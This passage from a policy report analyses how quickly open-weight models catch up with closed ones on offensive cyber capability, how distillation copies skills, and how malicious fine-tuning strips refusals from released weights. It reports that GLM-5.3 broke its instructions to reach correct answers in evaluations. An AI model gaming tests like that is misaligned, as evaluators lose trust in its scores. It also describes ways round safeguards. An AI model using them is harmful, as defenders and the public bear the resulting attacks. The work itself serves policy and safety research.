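AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks containing deliberate weaknesses. It published detailed results for one range, "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro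 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

AISI's overall estimate is therefore four to seven months. AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has few of them and cannot tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may lose track of a long plan. A model that stalls only because it loses track of the plan may soon stop doing so, since developers are working hard on long tasks for ordinary commercial reasons.

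The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so actual costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra runs help only with attacks the model sometimes completes.

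AISI treats the lag as "preparation time" for defenders, much like Toner's adaptation buffer, and says it has shortened. By its account, the lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it had not published the tests behind that range, so outsiders can't examine the comparison. AISI also warns that the new figure does not predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were among the largest it had seen.

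### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, available as a service from 16 July 2026, was an early test of that warning. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) evaluated it jointly before the weights came out. One test was ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

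The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The leading US models achieved arbitrary code execution, the top of the scale, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from the outputs of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking.

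On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, so the result shows that the model can complete the attack but gives little indication of how often. If the true rate is 10% and the runs are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success and would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. In a real company, the failed attempts might well alert someone, but the test range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI / CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access and someone directs it to.

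These results are preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench. Scores also vary with the test set-up. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published the same month, gave that model 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points lower than in this evaluation. The security company Irregular reached a similar judgement in a separate test. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a clear improvement over GLM-5.2 in sustaining long attacks, but reports no verified solutions on a harder set of problems.

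Open models trailed closed ones by under five months in building complete exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model was so capable at exploiting flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the model once it was public and found that it could build complete exploits without human help. They say the first model to do so was Mythos Preview, which appeared in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restrictions that would affect it, but CAISI, in an assessment of 17 September, also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

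The preparation time helped somewhat. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But the flaws still had to be repaired, and users had to install the repairs. Epoch AI tested that last stage in October 2026. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the code can work out what was broken. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Once attackers have such a model, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, however long open models took to catch up.

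GLM-5.3 shares one ability with Mythos Preview but is not necessarily its equal. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber capability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August, closed models reached that level in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks in tests by Irregular, but broke its instructions to get the right answers in separate evaluations. A benchmark that counts those answers would overstate the model's skill, although a willingness to ignore rules is itself a concern in a hacking tool.

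### Whether the lag is shrinking

One published measurement of how far open models trail closed ones comes from Lyptus Research, which ran 291 offensive hacking tasks. The Decoder reported the findings.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | Average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter test |
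| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, network range | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

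Nearly all the figures since the start of 2026 are between four and seven months, which is good agreement for such different methods. They support the first premise of the case against verification, that models near the frontier spread within months. The figures don't show a clear trend. AISI saw the lag in cyber capability shrink between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's October figure is at the top of AISI's new range, and the two groups use different tasks. A large jump by closed models would also lengthen the lag until an open-weight model matched it.

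Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also puts the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models at 5.7 months, so open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long. This gives defenders with access to a closed model an advantage, but it does not delay when any given capability becomes public.

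### What it takes to run an open-weight model

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to produce text at a useful speed. The memory required is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Developers and users can reduce it by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, which halves the memory, and still reproduced scores that Z.ai had reported.

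Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot has already done most of the compression. Holding the model in memory would take 49 of the largest gaming graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes each, or at least 12 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which have 141. A standard server with eight of the newer B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each, can hold the model with some room for the text it is processing. CAISI rented chips of these kinds to test GLM-5.2.

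Such a server is expensive for an individual but not for a company, a state or a successful criminal group. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $29,000 for a month of continuous use. Most large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token; Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, so the server is expensive to set up but can then produce a lot of text cheaply.

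People without a server can pay a hosting company by the token, which is how a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro can cost about a dollar, but the host could keep records and might notice an attack. People can also run the model on a home computer by keeping most of the weights in slower memory or on disk, but this takes much longer. At ten tokens a second, 100 million tokens take almost four months. A real run would be faster, because much of its text is input, which the computer reads more quickly than it writes, but it would still be too slow for a hacking campaign against an actively defended network.

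People without a server can wait for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold at most about 60 billion parameters at four bits each, so such a model is much smaller than Kimi K3. The finding concerns general performance and predates the 2026 jumps in hacking ability, and small models may do worse on long attacks. If it holds, a dangerous capability reaches people who can pay for a server after four to seven months, and people with a gaming computer up to several months later. The later date matters for a lone attacker who wants to leave no trace with a hosting company.

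None of this hardware helps training inspectors much. A server that runs Kimi K3 has only eight chips, and a company might own one for many innocent reasons.

### Errors in both directions

Every lag in the table runs from one public release to another, or close to it. Epoch AI notes that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its index includes only models with enough public results. The true gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model is therefore probably larger than the measured one. The unmeasured part matters for a treaty. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent follows five months after the release, the measured lag is five months, but inspectors inside the data centre could have had an eight-month lead on the open-weight model.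 Inspectors would also be the only outsiders able to date a model that a state trained in secret and never released.

Training aimed at benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter than it is. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them harder to the public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public set of repairs to real software, the model scored 75.3%, close to GPT-5.5's 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it scored 41.7% against GPT-5.5's 78.0%. Part of that difference may come from PortBench's difficulty, since scores can't differ much on a test easy enough for both models to get nearly everything right. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

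Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting a model to do its best, through better instructions, tools or more computation, and AISI says it made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Giving a model more tokens can matter much more. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is a closed model, but people who hold an open-weight model can keep looking for such gains for years, and can fine-tune it as well. Tests in the weeks after release don't measure these later gains.

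The institutes also tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse or block much of this work. The best open-weight model may therefore already be the most useful model available to an attacker, even when it is months behind, so the lag in usefulness to attackers could be zero or negative.

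The biggest gap in the evidence is in biology. AISI says its cyber results should not be used to infer anything about other capabilities, and the table has no row for biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but it did not check whether the answers were accurate. The non-profit SaferAI comes closest to an estimate. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, on cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the tasks it was set. This estimate is consistent with the cyber results but much too imprecise for planning. Specialised biological models, which need far less training computation, could have a quite different lag or be open from the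 start.

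## Experiments on distillation: what can be copied, and at what cost

Distillation lets a capability spread even when the developer keeps its weights closed, and it may partly explain how open-weight models come within months of the frontier. How much it weakens the case for inspecting training depends on how much of a model's ability another developer can copy by training on its answers, and on what that developer needs to have already.

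### How a student model learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that copies it the student. The classic method, from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), requires access to the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. For a language model, the possible answers are the tokens that could come next. The model computes a raw score z_i for each, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

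p_i(z; T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, and raising it evens out the probabilities. If three words have scores of 6, 3 and 0, their probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 3. A higher temperature makes it easier for the student to learn which wrong answers are nearly right. *ADS-C* (2026) cites an experiment on image classifiers in which scrambling the information about wrong answers removed most of the benefit of distillation.

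Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. *KDExplainer* (2021) writes out the loss for distillation, and with the scaling factor T² from the 2015 paper it becomes

L = α · CE(y, p(z_s; 1)) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(p(z_t; T) ‖ p(z_s; T))

Here z_s and z_t are the student's and the teacher's scores. The cross-entropy CE is large when the student gives a low probability to the correct answer y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. α sets the balance between the two terms. Raising the temperature T reduces the KL term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate.

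Anyone who has downloaded a teacher's weights can compute this loss. A closed service usually returns only text, so the copier has to train the student on the teacher's written answers, minimising

L = −Σ_t log p_s(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the question and y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers as the data. Each token shows only what the teacher chose and not what it nearly chose, but a long answer may set out the reasoning step by step.

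A copier can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them. The student then practices recovering from its own mistakes, which it can't do by reading the teacher's text. A copier with the teacher's weights can grade every token, and one with only a text service can still ask the teacher which of two answers is better. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar with its own models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a grader on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The copying experiments below mostly use written answers alone, so they may understate what a copier could achieve by combining methods.

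### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early results with written answers were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT. The data came from about 50,000 dialogues that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the largest of these runs used only about 10^19 FLOP.

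About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the imitation models did no better than their own base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, they did too 81% of the time, up from 13% before training, and 98% of their answers sounded authoritative, whether or not they were correct.

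Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20 on that test before imitation, 15 after training on the general conversations and 27 after training on the targeted examples. ChatGPT scored 31. Training on more conversations didn't help, but starting with a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows.

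### Copying reasoning in 2025

Distillation became more worrying when teacher models began to write out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of attempt that solve problems more likely. It then collected 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 of them contained reasoning, and for these DeepSeek generated several answers per question and kept only the correct ones. It fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on all the examples for two or three passes, but did not use reinforcement learning on them.

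The table shows their scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students; GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a test of programming. The computation is an upper estimate from the six-operations rule, assuming three passes.

| Base model of the student | Fine-tuning computation (FLOP) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
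|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.2 × 10^20 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.4 × 10^20 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 × 10^20 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1 × 10^21 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.5 × 10^21 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 5.4 × 10^21 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 itself, the teacher | | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

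Even the smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, by 28.9% to 9.3%, though it did much worse than GPT-4o on science and programming. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's examples. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, 25.6 points below the version distilled from R1.

DeepSeek's inference that small models do better by copying than by reinforcement learning may be too strong. *Compact Reasoning*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B beat R1 on some benchmarks. QwQ-32B is about the same size as the 32-billion-parameter student, but it learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Alibaba didn't disclose the training data, though, so outsiders can't rule out that it included other models' answers.

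A much smaller experiment produced a model that came close to its teacher on one test. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini. Its score rose from 49.0% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond and from 84.0% to 93.0% on MATH500, another set of competition problems.

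This took more help from the teacher than 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer 59,029 questions, then chose the 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, partly by the length of Gemini's reasoning. Choosing at random or by a single criterion gave AIME scores about 30% lower on average, but training on all 59,000 added little. The final score also depended on software that could insert "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. Without this, the student scored 50.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the student's final score was one problem below its teacher's.

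Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers as correct. The student must have learned something other than the answers, probably how to work through a problem and check each step. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites a finding by Lippmann and Yang that copying style accounts for a significant part of the reasoning gains from distillation. In 2023, copying style had made answers sound right without making them more accurate, but a reasoning model's style includes habits, such as rechecking a doubtful step, that improve its answers.

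### How close the student gets

One way to compare these studies is to ask what share of the distance between the starting model and the teacher each student covered:

G = (s_student − s_start) / (s_teacher − s_start)

where s is the score on a given test. For the 32-billion-parameter student of R1, the table uses the scores of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting point. This is the version of the base model that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, so those rows are approximate.

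| Student | Test | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, general ChatGPT conversations | Natural Questions | −45% |
| LLaMA-13B, targeted ChatGPT answers | Natural Questions | 64% |
| s1, without extra inference | AIME 2024 | 70% |
| s1, with extra inference | AIME 2024 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, taught by R1 | AIME 2024 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, taught by R1 | MATH-500 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, taught by R1 | GPQA Diamond | 58% |

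The student models do best on tests that resemble their training examples. Three quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or code, and only 10,124 were from science and engineering. The newer results therefore partly support the 2023 conclusion that imitation works for narrow tasks but is hard to do broadly. Copying one dangerous skill is easier than matching a frontier model at everything.

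The teacher also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other 32-billion-parameter models, each fine-tuned on 17,000 examples. One learned from QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ, and scored 43.3% on AIME, compared with its teacher's 50.0%. The other learned from R1 and scored 63.3%.

Gudibande and colleagues expected students to be "roughly upper-bounded" by their teachers, and all six of R1's students scored below it on every test in the first table. But a teacher's usual performance isn't a strict limit on its students. R1 gets an AIME problem right 79.8% of the time, yet it finds a correct answer at least once in 64 attempts for 90.0% of the problems. A copier can sample repeatedly and discard the failures, as DeepSeek did, and so train on better answers than the teacher usually gives. It can also combine several teachers, or add reinforcement learning afterwards, which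 DeepSeek thinks could substantially improve its students. The student of QwQ-32B-Preview passed its teacher on one test, scoring 56.8% on GPQA Diamond against 54.5%, though it stayed behind on AIME and MATH500. The GPQA difference is only four or five questions out of 198, so it may be chance. DeepSeek expects that advancing beyond human ability may require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs.

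The base model makes a large difference. With the same examples, the AIME score rose from 28.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student to 72.6% for the 32-billion one. A strong base can also learn from very few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers to 920 past AIME problems, and argues that fine-tuning on such a small set can beat reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base. The most likely explanation is that the base already had most of the required knowledge from pre-training. If so, a few good examples may not help a weaker model.

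Base models can also learn from a rival's answers without anyone intending to copy them. In a supplement to the published version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek says that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't add them intentionally, but accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Restricting who can query a closed model would not stop this, because ordinary customers publish the answers.

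### Skills the teacher refuses to show

Training on a closed model's outputs can give a copier harmful capabilities, even if the closed model has good safeguards and refuses to explain how to make a weapon. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on hazardous chemistry, open-weight models trained on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap with an unrestricted frontier model. Stronger teacher models and more training data increased the effect.

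That is less than the share that the better students recovered in mathematics, but enough to show that refusals do not fully prevent a skill from being copied. It is worrying that transfer depends on the teacher's strength, because transfer would then grow as frontier models improve, even if open-weight base models did not. However, the evidence covers only one area of chemistry, and transfer may be greater or smaller in biology or hacking. Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench would fit partial transfer, if The Decoder is right about which models K3 learned from.

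Students can also learn to refuse requests. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, and learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. A student may therefore learn hazardous skills from a teacher along with some tendency to refuse to use them, but whoever holds the student's weights can try to train that tendency away.

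### Making outputs harder to copy

*ADS-C* reviews the older defences, mostly for classifiers. A developer can retrain the teacher to be less useful to copiers, but this requires the original data and may be infeasible for a large model. A provider facing the kind of campaign that Anthropic alleges against Claude would want to watch for suspicious patterns of queries, but this fails against copiers whose queries look normal. Watermarks hidden in the outputs don't prevent copying, but they may help to prove it afterwards.

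Newer defences change the text itself. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states what they have to achieve as two conditions:

Acc(S_clean) − Acc(S_R) > δ

Acc(T) − Acc(T_R) ≤ ε

Acc is accuracy. S_clean is a student trained on ordinary outputs, and S_R is one trained on altered outputs. T and T_R are the teacher before and after the alteration. The defence should lower the student's accuracy by a large amount δ, and lower the accuracy that the teacher's paying customers get by at most a small amount ε.

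The best-known attempt is antidistillation sampling. The teacher normally picks each token according to its probability p. Under the defence it uses an adjusted score,

log p / τ + λ · Δ

where τ is a temperature, Δ estimates how much a token would harm a student that trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Since the developer doesn't know who will copy the model, it calculates Δ with a stand-in student of its own. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that when the defence was strong enough to cut the teacher's accuracy by about 20%, it cut the student's by about 40%, leaving the student worse than if it had never copied at all. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature until the teacher lost as much accuracy barely affected the student. But few customers would accept a 20% loss, so at this strength the method meets the first condition and fails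 the second. The outputs also contained recurring noise that a reader could notice.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, 2026) alters only the sentences that most influence a model's final answer, to make the changes harder to detect. The method consistently made students worse while preserving the teacher's performance, but the teachers had 7 and 12 billion parameters and the students had 1 to 3 billion, and a serious copier would use a much larger student. *Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes changing the style of the teacher's reasoning whenever a detector flags a malicious query, while keeping the answer correct. This spares ordinary customers, but how well it works depends on how accurate the detector is.

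These results may be too optimistic because of how researchers test the defences. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that the tests usually assume a copier who trains on all outputs equally, whereas a realistic copier would filter them or give more weight to the useful ones. In the 2025 experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues already filtered out badly formatted examples, and DeepSeek filtered out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. Standard filtering like this might well remove some of the noise that a defence adds. *The Distillation Game* also argues that hiding the chain of reasoning is not enough, because the rest of the output still contains useful information.

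No such defence can protect an open-weight teacher, because users run their own copies and can leave the defence out. They can also read the model's full output probabilities. A copier who finds a closed model well defended could therefore distil the best open-weight model instead, though that teacher would be several months behind the frontier.

### The cost of a copy, with the base model included

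Published figures are enough to work out the compute and money used to train R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student. R1's base, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-operations rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets a similar 2.9 × 10^24 with its own formulas. The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Turning the base into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000.

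The student trained on 4.3 billion tokens for two or three passes, which took between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If its chips did as much work per hour as V3's, training took 1,300 to 2,000 chip-hours and cost $2,700 to $4,000. DeepSeek also spent about $10,000 generating the examples, which brings the cost of the copy to about $14,000, roughly 1/400 of what R1 and its base had cost. Long reasoning texts are awkward to train on, so the real training cost may have been a few times higher than this estimate.

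However, that leaves out the compute used to train the student's base model. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens of pre-training. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that takes 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3 took.

| | R1 | R1's 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, $5.6 million | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about $5.6 million at V3's rate |
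| Adding reasoning | $294,000 | about $14,000 |
| Reasoning as a share of the total | 5% | 0.2% |

The copy was cheap because Alibaba had paid to train the base model and released it for free. A developer that had to train an equivalent base first would save about $280,000 out of $5.9 million by copying R1's reasoning. It would also save on research and failed experiments, which may have cost much more and aren't included in these figures. Other strong base models are also expensive to train. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 6 million hours on the newer H200 for Apertus-70B.

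Copying saves more computation when reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. If a developer spent half its computation on reinforcement learning, and a student model could get most of the benefit from examples, copying would save nearly half the total. R1's 5% is therefore probably a poor guide to models whose developers have put much more into reasoning.

### What copying leaves for inspectors to find

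Inspectors can't expect to detect the copying. The student's fine-tuning took 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/4,000 of a 10^25 threshold, and 64 chips running at V3's rate could have finished it in under a day and a half. Inspectors could look for the training runs that produced the base and the teacher, but in this case each base took about a third of 10^25 FLOP, so an agreement with a 10^25 threshold would have permitted the whole chain. The reply that states could have stopped the original training run holds for distillation only if the threshold is low enough to cover the bases, or if the capability first appears in a teacher above the threshold.

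Distillation also can't begin until outsiders have access to the teacher's answers. It shortens the lag L in the earlier sum W + H + L, but not the warning W or the delay H. If a state keeps a model for its own army, rivals can't copy it unless somebody steals its answers or weights.

The experiments suggest that copying helps a follower keep up more than it helps it overtake, which matters to states worried about a decisive lead. To pass its teacher in general ability, a follower would probably need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which would mean more of the large-scale training that inspectors look for. But counting FLOP alone would underestimate a follower's ability, since DeepSeek's distilled model beat the reinforcement-learning model built on the same base while using what DeepSeek describes as much less computation. Inspectors enforcing an agreement that limits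 what models can do would therefore have to test the models as well as count the chips.

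## Experiments on what a released model gives its users

Someone who downloads an open-weight model starts with the finished weights, whereas a copier must first train a student model to use the teacher's capabilities. The third premise of the case against verification is that the downloader can get dangerous capabilities from those weights without a large training run. Researchers have tested this premise by modifying models as an attacker might and measuring the resulting capabilities, and by giving novices a model and a laboratory and recording their progress.

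### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers who publish weights usually report how often the model refuses harmful requests, but outsiders learn little about the risk from this figure because an attacker can change the model after downloading it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They trained the model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in a dangerous field, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They measured the result and kept the modified weights private.

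They did this for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks the risk of AI that improves itself, but they left that out because the model was not close to a dangerous level and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to bring it there. Their imagined attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computation, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. What the attacker lacks must be mostly skill, because the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour, which is within the attacker's budget.

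Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. To judge the danger, Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same. The modified model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

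In cybersecurity the extra training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3. On five simulated networks, both models failed every time unless they had hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

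Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was generally the best of the four in biology, but often by a small margin. On the SecureBio tests it scored 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528. When gpt-oss was unmodified and had no web browsing, at least one of the other models matched or nearly matched it on most tests. They did not give the other models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

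OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to release the original model. A company that tests its own product has an interest in a reassuring result, but few developers publish even this much. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published results of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

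### How later open models changed the baseline

OpenAI thought the release was safe enough because the modified model was below High and other open models were already nearly as good. The comparison with other models becomes less reassuring when every developer uses it. If each new open-weight model scores 3 points above the best existing one, no single release adds much, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

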